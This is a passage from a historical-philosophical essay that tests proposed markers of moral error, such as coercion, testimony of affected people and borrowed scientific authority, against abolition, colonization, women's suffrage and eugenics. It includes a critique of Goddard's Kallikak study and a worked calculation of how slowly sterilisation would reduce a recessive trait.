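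In the United States, emancipation came through war. Lincoln proposed paid emancipation to the loyal slave states in 1862, but they refused. Congress did pay owners in Washington, D.C., up to $300 for each person freed. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the Civil War, many of them conscripts. Not all of this can be blamed on abolitionism, since the Confederacy began the fighting and the North at first fought to preserve the Union. But slavery in the South did not end by consent, and nobody in 1860 had a plausible plan to end it that way soon.

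A defender of the marker could say that slavery was itself a system of coercion and that only the balance of coercion matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that Kant similarly thought coercion could be justified when it was a "hindrance to a hindrance to freedom". Mill likewise denied that liberty includes doing as one likes with other people on the pretext that their affairs are one's own. These replies defend abolition, but they depend on judging who was wronging whom, which the simple marker was supposed to make unnecessary.

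The reasons for coercing slaveholders do not extend to compulsory vaccination or schooling. Jacobson, who refused a smallpox vaccination, was not enslaving anybody, yet most people now accept that a city may require vaccination during an epidemic. Compulsory schooling coerces both parents and children. Mill supported it, and proposed testing every child in a public examination each year and fining the father of any child who had failed to learn to read. He complained that the public resented interference with a man's control over his children more than interference with the man's own freedom.

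Coercion alone is a poor sign that a reform is wrong. Laws work through threats, so nearly every reform that becomes law, right or wrong, coerces somebody. If coercion is about equally common among right and wrong reforms, learning that a reform is coercive barely changes the odds that it is wrong.

### Force against the supposed beneficiaries

A more precise marker is force applied to the bodies or families of people whom a programme claims to help or improve, and who have no say in it. Having a say should mean being able to refuse, or at least sharing the power to make and change the rules. A hearing is not enough. Virginia gave Carrie Buck a hearing and a lawyer, but the lawyer had been a director of the colony that wanted to sterilise her, and at eighteen she was too young to vote.

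Emancipation passes under this version, because the force fell on owners and soldiers, but apprenticeship, the part of British emancipation that looks worst today, fails. From August 1834 the 1833 act turned most freed people over six into "apprentices", who had to work for their former owners without wages for up to 45 hours a week. Magistrates could have them flogged or sent to the treadmill. Supporters called this training for freedom, but the apprentices had no vote on it and could not decline. Protests in Britain and the colonies ended it in 1838, two years early for field workers. Mill later objected that limiting the number of beer houses treated workers like children under restraint, "to fit them for future admission to the privileges of freedom", an objection that applies with more force to apprenticeship.

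The marker also works outside the six cases. The Canadian government made residential schools compulsory for many Indigenous children in 1920, to assimilate them and, as officials saw it, improve their lives. About 150,000 children passed through these schools over more than a century, and thousands died. Most of their parents could not vote in federal elections until 1960 without giving up their legal status. Mill's exception for "barbarians" would have allowed this programme, so the sharper marker works better without it. The marker also fits Soviet collectivisation, which was supposed to enrich the peasants.

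The marker still raises false alarms. Children are made to attend school and get vaccinated for their own good, without having a say, and patients with severe anorexia are sometimes fed against their will. Eugenicists could point to these precedents. One answer is that schooling prepares children for a time when they will have a say, while sterilisation permanently takes away a choice. Another is that legislators send their own children to school, whereas nobody in the Virginia legislature expected his own family to be sterilised. Both differences were visible in 1924. But someone who already knows which programmes turned out badly can nearly always find a difference between them and the rest, so these extra conditions deserve less trust than the marker until they have worked on cases other than those that suggested them.

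The cases the marker misses are more serious. It mostly misses Prohibition, because the ban acted on trade more than on people's bodies and most adult men could vote for the legislators who ratified it. It also misses efforts to persuade gifted couples to have larger families. A programme can even avoid the marker by becoming crueller, if its supporters stop claiming to help its victims and call them enemies. Part of that gap closes if "improve" includes improving the population to which the victims belong. The marker then also covers sterilisation laws that offered the inmates no benefit.

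People can also be coerced into giving formal consent. The American Colonization Society, founded in 1816, undertook to move only people who agreed to go, but some owners freed enslaved people only on condition that they left for Liberia. Swedish institutions later gave inmates much the same choice when they made release conditional on sterilization.

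## Testimony of the people affected

Formal consent given under pressure is hard to interpret, but people also say what they think of a practice or a plan without being asked for consent. Their opinions suggest another marker, which is that a reform is suspect when the people it claims to help reject it, and so is a practice when the people who live under it condemn it. The marker leaves out everyone else whom a reform affects. Slaveholders, for example, naturally condemned abolition, and their complaints are little evidence of whether it was right.

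### Why it counts, and how hearers discount it

Affected people know facts that others don't. An enslaved field hand knew how often the overseer used the whip, while a visiting clergyman might see only the household on a Sunday. Affected people also suffer the consequences of any mistake, which gives them a reason to think hard about what a plan would do to them. They can still be wrong, since people usually know more about whether a rule hurts them than about what it does to trade or to their grandchildren.

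The value of testimony also depends on what the speaker risks by giving it. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, tells in his *Narrative* (1845) of an enslaved man who told a stranger on the road that his master treated him badly. The stranger was his master, Colonel Lloyd, who owned too many people to know them all by sight. A few weeks later, Lloyd sold the man to a trader from Georgia. Douglass thought such cases helped explain why enslaved people, when asked, nearly always said they were content. If they would have said so whether or not it was true, their answer is almost no evidence of contentment, whereas a complaint is strong evidence of mistreatment because they had good reason to keep quiet.

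In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer's prejudice leads him to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where prejudice keeps a white Alabama jury from believing a Black defendant. Fricker is mostly concerned with the wrong to the speaker, but the hearers also lose knowledge they could have had.

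Running away was about the clearest way an enslaved person could condemn slavery. But in 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, told the state's medical association that runaways suffered from a disease, which he named drapetomania, from the Greek words for a runaway and for madness. He thought masters could prevent it by treating submissive people kindly and whipping those who turned sulky without cause. On this theory, no number of escapes could count against slavery, because each was another case of the disease. The flaw was apparent even then. In 1856 Frederick Law Olmsted, a Northern journalist who later co-designed Central Park, pointed out that white indentured servants used to run away too, and suggested in jest that traders had brought the disease to Africa from Europe.

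### Equiano, Prince and Douglass

Olaudah Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* appeared in London in 1789, as Parliament was beginning to debate the slave trade. It gave British readers a former slave's account of kidnapping in Africa, the Atlantic crossing and the West Indies. In 1792 two newspapers alleged that Equiano came from the Danish West Indies and had never seen Africa. He answered with letters from people who had known him when he first reached England.

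The literary scholar Vincent Carretta reopened the question when he found a baptismal record and a naval muster roll that both give Equiano's birthplace as Carolina. Scholars still disagree about how to interpret them. If the records are right, his chapters on Africa and the crossing are based on what others had told him. His account of the Caribbean, where he worked for years, does not depend on where he was born. John Newton, the former slave-ship captain, had also described the holds in 1788, with people lying "like books upon a shelf".

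Mary Prince, born into slavery in Bermuda, dictated her *History* in London in 1831. She described floggings and years of work in salt ponds that left her legs covered in boils. She answered the claim that slaves were happy and did not want freedom by saying, "I never heard a slave say so." Her last owner, John Wood, attacked her morals, and a writer in *Blackwood's Magazine* attacked both her and her editor, Thomas Pringle. Pringle's wife and other women examined Prince's back and confirmed the scars in a letter that he added to a later edition. Wood still won a libel suit against Pringle in 1833, because Pringle could not produce witnesses from the Caribbean.

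In his book, Douglass named his owners and the places where he had worked, so anyone could check his account. A. C. C. Thompson, a white acquaintance of those owners, wrote to a Delaware newspaper that he had known Douglass as an uneducated slave who could not have written such a book. Douglass thanked him for confirming that he had been a slave in Maryland, which some Northerners doubted. He could not have answered Thompson in court, because the law did not admit Black testimony against white people. After white shipyard workers in Baltimore beat him, a magistrate would do nothing unless a white witness came forward.

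Defenders of slavery could reply that the witness was immoral, that a white editor had made the story up, or that most slaves were content. Readers could check these replies against scars, names, dates and the law of evidence. Enslaved people had also shown their opposition to slavery for centuries by escaping and rebelling, which Anderson thinks did more to change free people's minds than moral argument alone. By 1845 an open-minded reader had plenty of testimony against slavery, and almost none in its favour from people who could safely have criticised it.

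### Colonization

The testimony of the people affected is most useful in judging the colonization scheme, because respectable people favoured the scheme and many of those its supporters claimed to help rejected it within weeks.

Robert Finley, a Presbyterian minister, organized the American Colonization Society in Washington in December 1816. Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, helped found it, and Bushrod Washington, a Supreme Court justice and nephew of the first president, became its head. Some Northern supporters hoped it would encourage slaveholders to free the people they enslaved, while many slaveholders who supported it wanted free Black people out of the country. Some Black leaders also liked the idea of colonization. Paul Cuffe, a Massachusetts shipowner of African and Native American descent, had already taken 38 settlers to Sierra Leone because he doubted that Black people would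 ever enjoy full citizenship in America.

On 15 January 1817 almost 3,000 Black men filled Bethel Church in Philadelphia to discuss the new society. PBS's *Forten letter to Cuffe* recounts that three prominent ministers spoke in favour of emigration. James Forten, a wealthy sailmaker and friend of Cuffe's, then asked those in favour to say yes, and nobody did. When he called for the noes, the shout seemed likely to bring down the walls. Forten wrote to Cuffe ten days later that the men thought slaveholders wanted to be rid of them "so as to make their property more secure".

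The Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History* reports that the leaders had expected an endorsement. The Museum of the American Revolution's *Freedom's Prophet* describes the vote as a rebuke to them for embracing colonization without consulting anyone. Forten still privately favoured emigration, but he joined the majority in opposing the Society. A white reformer who had consulted only the best-known Black Philadelphians would have misjudged what their community wanted.

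That August, within eight months of the Society's founding, a second meeting published an address to the city's white inhabitants. The address was very polite about the Society's founders, but its objections were specific. It argued that owners would send away the people most likely to resist and keep the submissive ones, which would make slavery more secure. If owners freed people only on condition that they leave, families would be broken up as they had been in Africa. It also predicted that settlers without schooling or trades would live in misery.

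Black opinion varied, though. PBS also reprints a resolution of 24 January 1817 in which free Black people in Richmond, Virginia, called the Society's purpose "laudable" and asked Congress for land on the Missouri River or elsewhere in America as an alternative to exile. Virginia was a slave state, so they may have chosen their words carefully. People at a New York meeting in 1831 did not object to sending enslaved Southerners somewhere they could be free, but they protested against the Society's descriptions of free Black people as degraded and immoral.

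David Walker, a Black clothes dealer in Boston, was much less polite in his *Appeal* of 1829. He called colonization a slaveholders' plot to separate free Black people from the enslaved, so that the enslaved would stay ignorant. He also insisted that America belonged more to Black people, who had enriched it with their blood and tears, than to whites.

The white abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison took longer to reach a similar view. In the late 1820s he gave a Fourth of July address at a Boston church where the Society took a collection, and he later admitted that he had approved of the Society without reading any of its reports. When he read them around 1830, expecting to defend it, he found excuses for slavery and contempt for free Black people. In *Thoughts on African Colonization* (1832), he recalled that until then he had seen "nothing but unanimity" in the free states. Yet the second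 half of the book reprints Black protests going back to 1817. Even Garrison, by then a fierce critic of the Society, described agreement that existed mainly among white people as if everyone had shared it.

The Society's friends accused Garrison of talking Black people into opposing it, which is another way of discounting their testimony. Garrison replied that he had not converted a dozen, because no conversions were necessary. Forten's letter to him of 23 February 1831 supports this. Forten wrote that Black Americans opposed the scheme, and regretted that a New Jersey woman had given the Society a thousand dollars that could have encouraged craftsmen to take Black apprentices.

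Many of the emigrants, meanwhile, were dying. Shick, in *A quantitative analysis of Liberian colonization from 1820 to 1843*, counts 4,571 people who arrived in Liberia in those years. Only 1,819 still lived in the settlements in 1843, and the great majority of the others had died. *Sugar and coffee*, a dissertation on the settlers' farming, estimates that about 48 percent of the immigrants of 1822 to 1843 died, usually within their first year. Shick describes a common belief that Black people's race would protect them on a coast notorious for European deaths, but it did not protect those who came from America.

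The Philadelphians had not predicted these deaths, because they feared want and ignorance more than fever. The deaths show how much was at stake, but they are not evidence of foresight. The Philadelphians' forecast that colonization would make slavery permanent is hard to assess, because the scheme moved too few people to test it. By Garrison's figures, the Society had transported about 2,000 people in fifteen years, while a Senate committee put the yearly increase of the enslaved population at 57,000 or more. The Philadelphians were clearly right that they were at home in the United States and did not want to leave. They also had good grounds to suspect the motives behind a plan for their benefit that nobody had asked them about.

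In 1827, however, settlers in Monrovia published an address saying that they enjoyed a freedom they had never known in America. They may well have meant it, but the address could not include the views of settlers who had died. The Society and most of its American critics also paid little attention to the Africans who already lived on the land.

Opinion in the affected group could also change. After Reconstruction collapsed in the 1870s, many poor Black Southerners wanted to leave for Liberia, and prominent Black leaders tried to stop them. The rejection of colonization in 1817 was evidence about a particular plan under the conditions of that time, and it would have been a mistake to assume that it also held for people facing terror sixty years later.

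Garrison counted free Black people's rejection heavily against the Society's plans but gave their assent little weight in favour. He argued that the Society deserved no support if its plans went against their wishes and interests, however pure its motives. But he also wrote that if they all agreed to go, his hostility "would scarcely abate one jot", because their assent could not justify the Society's principles. Giving rejection more weight than assent seems roughly right where people have few good options, since they may accept a bad offer because everything else is worse.

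### Women against the vote

Women's suffrage is a harder case, because women organised against it. In 1882 thirteen Boston women formed a committee against giving women the vote in city elections. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts*, they came from the city's upper class, and their husbands included businessmen, professors and state legislators. They argued that women did more good through charity, their children and their influence over men, and that voting would be a burden. Their cause later drew a broader following. An essay in *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, a 1916 collection introduced by Bernbaum, claims 36,761 women members, among them cooks, housemaids, doctors and clerks. The state's suffrage association claimed more than 58,000 members in 1915.

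In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in municipal elections. A bill to allow it had passed the lower house the year before but failed in the senate by 24 votes to 14, and opponents persuaded the legislature to ask the public. Women qualified to vote for school committees could take part. The anti-suffragists urged women not to vote, arguing that women who opposed voting could hardly be expected to go to the polls to show it (Berenson, 2019, *The Campaign for Women's Suffrage in Massachusetts, 1869-95*).

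About 187,000 men voted no and 87,000 voted yes. Among the women, 22,204 voted yes and 861 voted no. Berenson gives 864 noes, but the combined totals in Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* fit the lower figure. Supporters of women's suffrage cited the 96 percent of women who voted that wanted the municipal vote, and opponents cited the roughly 96 percent of eligible women who did not vote.

Neither number measures what women wanted. The boycott kept many opponents at home, so the yes vote overstates support. The abstentions overstate opposition even more, because they include women who were busy, indifferent, unaware of the poll or unwilling to register for a nonbinding vote. The anti-suffragists counted every abstention as a no, so they could claim victory at any turnout below half. Some opponents did register and vote no. *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (Acton Historical Society, 2016) quotes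 a report that a few women in Concord registered for that purpose.

People at the time had better evidence than an advisory poll of whether women would use the vote. In 1888, when Protestants and Catholics were fighting over Boston's schools, the number of women registered to vote rose from 3,200 to 25,000 before the school committee election. In New Zealand, about four-fifths of the women on the rolls voted in their first national election in 1893. Many women who ignored the advisory poll would probably have used a vote that counted.

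A 1913 bill would have let Massachusetts women vote on suffrage again, but Bernbaum says suffragists worked against it because they knew how few women supported them. He was a partisan, and the suffragists had reason to distrust another poll that their opponents could win through abstentions. Still, the episode makes it harder to believe that they were certain of a majority.

After the 1895 referendum, the suffragist Alice Stone Blackwell asked why women who did not care to vote should prevent those who did from voting. The men in Bethel Church feared that colonization would remove them from their own country. A woman who rejected suffrage, by contrast, could mostly stay home on election day, but if her view prevailed, women who wanted to vote could not. Testimony about what people want for themselves carries more weight than testimony about what others like them should be allowed to have.

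Bernbaum answered that the vote was a duty as well as a privilege, so a conscientious woman could not simply ignore it, and that if many voters stayed home, elections would go to party bosses and selfish interests. This argument deserved a hearing, but it was about how elections work, and a woman's experience of her own life gave her no special authority on that.

### Adaptive preferences

Suffragists had another explanation for why some women opposed them. The declaration adopted at Seneca Falls in 1848 accused man of trying to make woman "willing to lead a dependent and abject life". Philosophers now call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If women had adjusted their preferences to their dependent position, their contentment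 with it would be weak evidence in its favour.

But people can use this reply against almost any testimony. Cartwright dismissed people who rejected slavery by claiming they had a defect, and a careless suffragist could do the same to women who rejected the vote. Bernbaum reports that suffragists called indifferent women "unenlightened", and that men took this as an insult to their mothers, wives and sisters.

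To avoid this, a critic needs some evidence of pressure or ignorance that doesn't depend on disagreeing with the speaker. Colonel Lloyd's sale of the man who complained is such evidence. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argued similarly that wives had good reason to keep quiet about violent husbands they had to go on living with. A critic can also consider what people think after trying the alternative. Former slaves overwhelmingly tried to keep their freedom. Many former anti-suffragists registered to vote in 1920, though one whom the National Park Service quotes said that she had not believed in suffrage and was only doing her political duty.

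The Boston committee's members had money, education and access to the press, so fear does not explain their opposition very well. A simpler explanation is that they already had much of what the vote would give to others. Unlike a widow working in a textile mill, a state senator's wife could influence a law by talking to her husband. The National Park Service says that anti-suffrage arguments also often reflected fears about sharing public life with immigrant, Black and working-class women. The committee's members may have described their own interests quite accurately while knowing little about the lives of those who needed the vote more. This explanation does not fit every opponent. Boston newspapers reported a Black anti-suffrage organisation in 1913, and some Black women objected to the campaign because they expected white officials to keep them from voting anyway.

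It therefore matters who claims to speak for a group and how they know its opinion. *The Remonstrance*, the anti-suffragists' newsletter, announced that the "great majority" of women did not want the ballot. Berenson notes that its anonymous editor was a male journalist, Frank Foxcroft. The vote in Bethel Church is stronger evidence of the community's opinion, because nearly 3,000 people took part and overruled their own leaders. But it excluded women, and no meeting in Philadelphia could poll the enslaved people of the South.

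Sometimes the people affected disagree. Women's testimony could not settle the question of Prohibition because women campaigned on both sides. Women led much of the campaign against the saloon on behalf of drinkers' wives and children. In 1929 other women, led by Pauline Sabin, a wealthy Republican, founded an organisation to repeal Prohibition, and it soon claimed more than a million members. They also said they were protecting their children, from bootleggers and contempt for the law.

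### Those who cannot testify, and those nobody asked

Testimony cannot be used to test reforms on behalf of animals, infants or people not yet born, because they cannot say whether they object. This does not make such reforms wrong, since otherwise it would be wrong to protect a baby or a horse.

Most of the people eugenicists wanted to sterilise could speak for themselves, unlike the unborn, for whom eugenicists claimed to act. Legislators generally did not consult them. When officials did hold hearings, as they did for Carrie Buck, they had usually decided beforehand that the person was too mentally defective for the answers to matter. A diagnosis of feeble-mindedness thus served to discount testimony, much as drapetomania did. Some people in the institutions did have severe disabilities and may not have understood the operation. That was a reason to find out what each person understood,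 which could not be done in a hearing of a few minutes.

Leilani Muir entered an Alberta institution in 1955, when she was ten. Surgeons sterilised her at fourteen, and staff told her they were removing her appendix. Later tests showed that her intelligence was normal. She sued the province, and in 1996 a court heard her account and awarded her about C$740,000.

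## Scientific authority behind moral programmes

Officials could ignore what people like Leilani Muir said about themselves because a diagnosis of feeble-mindedness seemed scientific. The diagnosis also seemed to settle what the state should do with them, though no diagnosis can settle that alone. *Borrowed scientific authority* means presenting a value judgment as a scientific finding, or overstating a finding so that it seems to settle a question of value. If this is more common in moral errors than in moral corrections, it is a sign of error.

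Kite (1912), in *Unto The Third Generation*, drew on her work collecting family histories for a New Jersey institution, and complained that society "seems unaware that such degenerates should not be allowed to marry". Whether the law should let someone marry is a value judgment, but she wrote as if it were a fact that people had overlooked. A value judgment can also be part of a technical term. In *The Science of Life*, a popular book of about 1930, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells blamed much vice and pauperism on "pockets of evil germ-plasm".

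Evidence can also support a moral argument honestly. Defenders of the British slave trade said it trained sailors for the navy. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson went through ships' muster rolls and showed that crews died at a far higher rate on slave voyages than in other trades. Anyone could check his count and see that his argument also relied on the premise that sailors' deaths matter, so his opponents could dispute either one.

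### What eugenicists claimed

Francis Galton looked up eminent Britons in biographical dictionaries and found that a surprising number were related. As Time recounts, he concluded that talent is inherited, although eminent fathers also leave their sons money, schooling and friends. Experimental History's *How to keep cakes moist and cause the greatest tragedies* quotes the three stages in which he expected eugenics to spread. People would first accept its importance "as a fact", then consider putting it into practice, and finally take it into the national conscience "like a new religion".

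In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which seemed to supply the mechanism of inheritance. Mendel had found that some traits, such as tallness, pass from parent to offspring in fixed ratios. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, ended an early textbook by applying Mendel's findings to people. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark that "education is to man what manure is to the pea", by which he meant that it improves the individual but not the offspring.

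In the United States, the Carnegie Institution funded the biologist Charles Davenport's research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. In 1910 Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office beside it, with money from Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow. The office trained field workers to collect family histories, which Davenport interpreted as evidence that single Mendelian factors caused traits as complex as alcoholism. In 1912 he predicted that segregating "defectives" for one generation would reduce their number to "practically nothing". Exhibitions promoted eugenics to the public with stuffed guinea pigs, whose coat colours do follow Mendel's rules. On one chart, quoted by Time, visitors read that "unfit human traits" such as pauperism and criminality followed the same rules.

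Universities gave eugenics further standing. In *On the Scope and Importance to the State*, a 1907 lecture at Oxford, the statistician Karl Pearson said the new science would soon require endowments, a laboratory and a share of the curriculum. Galton's bequest paid for a chair at University College London in 1911, and Pearson was the first to hold it. Harvard University Press printed Castle's textbook *Genetics and Eugenics* (1916) three times in eight months. By the late 1920s several hundred American colleges taught the subject.

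Hansen (2018), in *Thomas C. Leonard. Illiberal Reformers*, agrees with Leonard that eugenics was science rather than marginal pseudo-science, and that scientists, university presidents and journal editors endorsed its policies as well as its theory. Eugenicists therefore had real scientific authority on heredity, but they extended that authority to deciding who should have children.

### The Kallikak family

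The most famous American evidence was *The Kallikak Family* (Goddard, 1912). Henry Goddard was a psychologist at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey. According to The Ladd School's *Dr. Henry Goddard & The Kallikak Family*, he was the first to translate Alfred Binet's intelligence test into English, he introduced the word "moron", and his book went through thirteen editions in twenty years. Goddard used the test to identify people he thought nobody could help, although Binet had designed it to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help.

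Goddard's book begins with a resident he called Deborah, who had arrived at the institution at the age of eight. By twenty-two she could run an electric sewing machine, make furniture and play the cornet from sheet music, but she scored a mental age of nine on Binet's test. Goddard wrote that she would lead a vicious and criminal life outside the institution, and he attributed this to "bad stock".

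Goddard traced her family back to a soldier of the American Revolution, whom he called Martin Kallikak. Martin had a son by an unnamed girl at a tavern, and later married a respectable Quaker. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl, of whom he classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal. He could not classify the other 291. He found no feeble-mindedness among 496 descendants of the marriage, and called the comparison "a natural experiment in heredity".

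It was a poor experiment, because the two branches also differed in wealth, schooling and surroundings. The book contains some evidence that upbringing mattered. Good families took in four daughters from the first two generations of the "bad" branch, and Goddard judged all four normal, though a later girl raised by a good family turned out "dull" but a cheerful worker. He also reported that 41 couples in which both partners were feeble-minded had 222 feeble-minded children and only two normal ones, close to what Mendel's rules predict for a recessive condition. The two exceptions appear to be sisters whom good families had brought up. Goddard suggested a misclassification, a different father or a rare genetic combination as possible explanations, but not upbringing.

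The field workers relied on reputation to judge people long dead. One old farmer who told Kite about the tavern girl admitted that he had never seen her. They sometimes judged living people by appearance alone. In a chapter that Kite mostly wrote, Goddard printed her account of visiting a boy whom scarlet fever had left deaf: "A glance sufficed to establish his mentality, which was low." Aylward and colleagues report that later scholars found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication throughout Goddard's research.

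Goddard was more careful about policy than Davenport. He thought sterilisation a makeshift until scientists understood heredity better, and preferred to house the feeble-minded in colonies. But he promised that colonies would cut the feeble-minded population of the United States from 300,000 to 100,000 in a generation. In his preface, he conceded that the book makes "rather dogmatic statements" and draws conclusions that "do not seem scientifically warranted from the data", for the benefit of the lay reader. He asked scientists, but not the public, to reserve judgment until a larger book appeared.

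### How fast selection works

Anyone who knew some algebra could test promises like these. Suppose, as most geneticists then did, that feeble-mindedness is recessive, so that only people who inherit the gene from both parents show it. People with one copy are healthy carriers. Let *q* be the gene's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies at that place in the population's heredity. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a share *q²* of them have the condition and a share *2q(1 − q)* are carriers. If nobody with the condition has children, only carriers pass the gene on, and its frequency in the next generation is

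*q(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q²) = q ÷ (1 + q)*.

After *n* generations it is *q ÷ (1 + nq)*. If one person in 100 has the condition at the start, *q* is 0.1, and the number of cases falls like this:

| Generations | Gene frequency | Cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 25 |
| 22 | 0.031 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.010 | 1 |

Progress slows because carriers hold a growing share of the remaining genes. Carriers already outnumber people with the condition 18 to 1 at the start.

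Punnett published figures of this kind in 1917, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) reports that he calculated 22 generations to get from one in 100 to one in 1,000, another 68 to reach one in 10,000, and another 216 to reach one in 100,000. The first two add up to the 90 in the table. From a more realistic start of three per 1,000, Punnett thought that reaching one in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Goddard's 300,000 people were also about three per 1,000 Americans. Starting from that frequency, one generation of perfect segregation would have reduced their number by about a tenth, to 270,000, which is still far more than 100,000.

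Opponents of sterilisation soon quoted Punnett, but he still supported eugenics. He concluded that eugenicists needed to find the carriers and restrict their childbearing as well, which on his assumptions meant about a tenth of the population.

The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1924 that, even on Punnett's assumptions, selection would cut the number of cases by 17.4 percent in the first generation and by more than 40 percent over three generations. The table also shows most of the reduction in the early generations. Fisher also argued that selection would work faster because feeble-minded people tended to have children with each other. The mathematics is correct, but his evidence for this tendency came from Goddard.

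Britain's Eugenics Society, which had paid Fisher £100 a year early in his career, distributed thousands of copies of his article. Its president, Bernard Mallet, then asked him for a longer pamphlet to impress doctors. Mallet wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand", perhaps with "a mathematical formula or two". The formula was there to lend the pamphlet authority and discourage questions.

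Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had worked with mentally deficient patients for years, estimated that only one in twenty had parents whom doctors had certified as defective. Sterilising every certified person would therefore prevent at most 5 percent of cases in a generation, and a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer. Within months the Eugenics Society dropped Fisher's number from its pamphlet. Its general secretary complained that Fisher now described the number as an academic calculation and would not say what reduction he expected in practice. In July 1931 the House of Commons rejected the Society's bill for voluntary sterilisation by 167 votes to 89.

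A 17 percent reduction in mental deficiency is appreciable, so Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* goes too far in repeating the common account that the mathematics showed sterilisation would never appreciably reduce it. The historian Diane Paul writes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* that the calculation does not seem to have led any committed eugenicist to give up. Supporters stopped promising quick results and said that a small reduction was better than none. The American geneticist H. S. Jennings, who had explained the slowness of selection to the public, wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain".

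Keeping a conclusion after the evidence changes is not always a fault. Clarkson would still have opposed the slave trade if his count of dead sailors had been wrong, but he had openly given another reason, that the trade wronged Africans. Jennings's remark also depends on a moral judgment, that preventing such a birth justifies what the state would do to the parents, and gene frequencies can't support or refute that judgment.

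### The same authority against reform

Like eugenicists, some defenders of slavery claimed scientific authority. From the 1830s the Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton measured hundreds of skulls and ranked the races by brain size. His followers argued that the races had separate origins, a theory called polygenism, and one of them, the Alabama physician Josiah Nott, used it to defend slavery. Most defenders of slavery preferred to argue from the Bible, which polygenism contradicted. John Bachman, a minister and naturalist in Charleston, insisted that all humans were one species but still supported slavery, so people's views on the biology evidently did not determine their views on slavery.

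In an 1854 lecture, Frederick Douglass complained that polygenists, who held that the races had separate origins, compared the handsomest European heads with the least flattering African ones in their books. He then argued that even if they were right about separate origins, Black people would still be human beings with the same rights.

Official statistics served the same purpose. The 1840 census appeared to show that one in 162 Black Northerners was insane or an "idiot", against one in 1,558 in the South. John C. Calhoun, then Secretary of State, cited such figures in 1844 as proof that freedom harmed Black people. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, had already compared the census tables and found that they listed insane Black residents in Northern towns where they counted no Black residents at all. The 133 people listed as Black and insane in Worcester were white patients at the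 state asylum.

Some physicians also used their medical authority to oppose women's suffrage. Sir Almroth Wright, a bacteriologist who had developed a typhoid vaccine, told readers of *The Times* in 1912 that a woman's mind was "always threatened with danger from the reverberations of her physiological emergencies". His work on typhoid gave him no special knowledge of whether women were fit to vote. Women in New Zealand had been voting for nearly twenty years by then, so anyone who thought their physiology made them unfit could have checked whether their voting had done any harm.

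These cases change how to use the marker, but they do not count against it. Borrowed scientific authority is a reason to doubt whichever side relies on it, and in the disputes over slavery and suffrage that side often held the consensus view. Campaigners for Prohibition also borrowed it when they persuaded states to require school lessons that treated alcohol as a poison in any amount, as did the Soviet government when it backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories of heredity. Still, a contemporary could not judge a dispute simply by counting how often each side borrowed scientific authority, because a good cause can also attract bad science.

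### What a layman could have checked in 1915

A newspaper reader in 1915 had good reason to trust the experts about heredity. Punnett's figures did not appear until 1917, and although Hardy had published the underlying rule in 1908, few readers could have worked out what it meant for sterilisation. Readers also could not have discovered fabrication in Goddard's records.

They could have read Goddard's preface, though, and noticed that he had left three-fifths of the "bad" branch unclassified. They could also have asked, without knowing any genetics, how the Kallikaks compared with their poor neighbours. Pearson, himself a leading eugenicist, had explained the need for such comparisons in *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909). Investigators in a manufacturing town had traced the families of several hundred mentally defective children, found a great deal of drinking, and concluded that alcoholic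 parents were a chief cause of the defect. Pearson suggested also tracing the families of normal children from the same school districts, since otherwise nobody could tell whether drinking was any less common among them.

Experts also disagreed in public. In 1913 David Heron, who worked in Pearson's laboratory, listed technical flaws in Davenport's work, and Paul says that his critiques were very well publicised. *A Warning to Eugenists*, a short notice from January 1915, reported a government plant scientist's opinion that "complete analysis of characters in man is impossible at present". A layman could see that the question was still open without having to decide who was right.

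The most useful check was to assume, as Douglass had, that the scientists were right about all the facts, and ask what followed. This would have raised some false alarms, because health boards that ordered vaccination also spoke as if medicine alone settled the matter, and seldom explained why a neighbour's safety justified a fine. But the judges in Jacobson's case had set out that argument in 1905. A reader who applied the check to Goddard's colonies would have found an argument about public expense, crime and vice, and could then have asked whether it justified confining Deborah for life.

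## Who opposed eugenics, and on what grounds

From 1905 on, governors, judges, clergymen, biologists and journalists published objections to eugenics. They objected for very different reasons, some of which would have counted equally against reforms that most people now approve of.

### Governors and members of Parliament

In March 1905 Pennsylvania's legislature became the first in America to pass a sterilisation bill, a measure "for the prevention of idiocy". Governor Samuel Pennypacker vetoed it in a message reprinted in Teaching American History's *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law*. He noted that the bill let surgeons choose whichever operation they thought "safest and most effective", which would allow them to cut off the inmates' heads. His main objection was that parents had entrusted their children to the institutions for training, and the state now proposed to experiment on them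 for society's benefit without consent. The children could not give it, and nobody would ask their parents. Pennypacker also doubted that the plan would work, since many causes of idiocy were unknown and one closely supervised institution had seen only three births in ten years.

These objections were sound in 1905 and most people would accept them now. But Pennypacker also wrote that humanity should bear its own ills rather than escape them through knowledge gained by cruelty to other creatures. Followed consistently, that principle would have stopped the animal experiments behind the diphtheria antitoxin, which was already saving children's lives.

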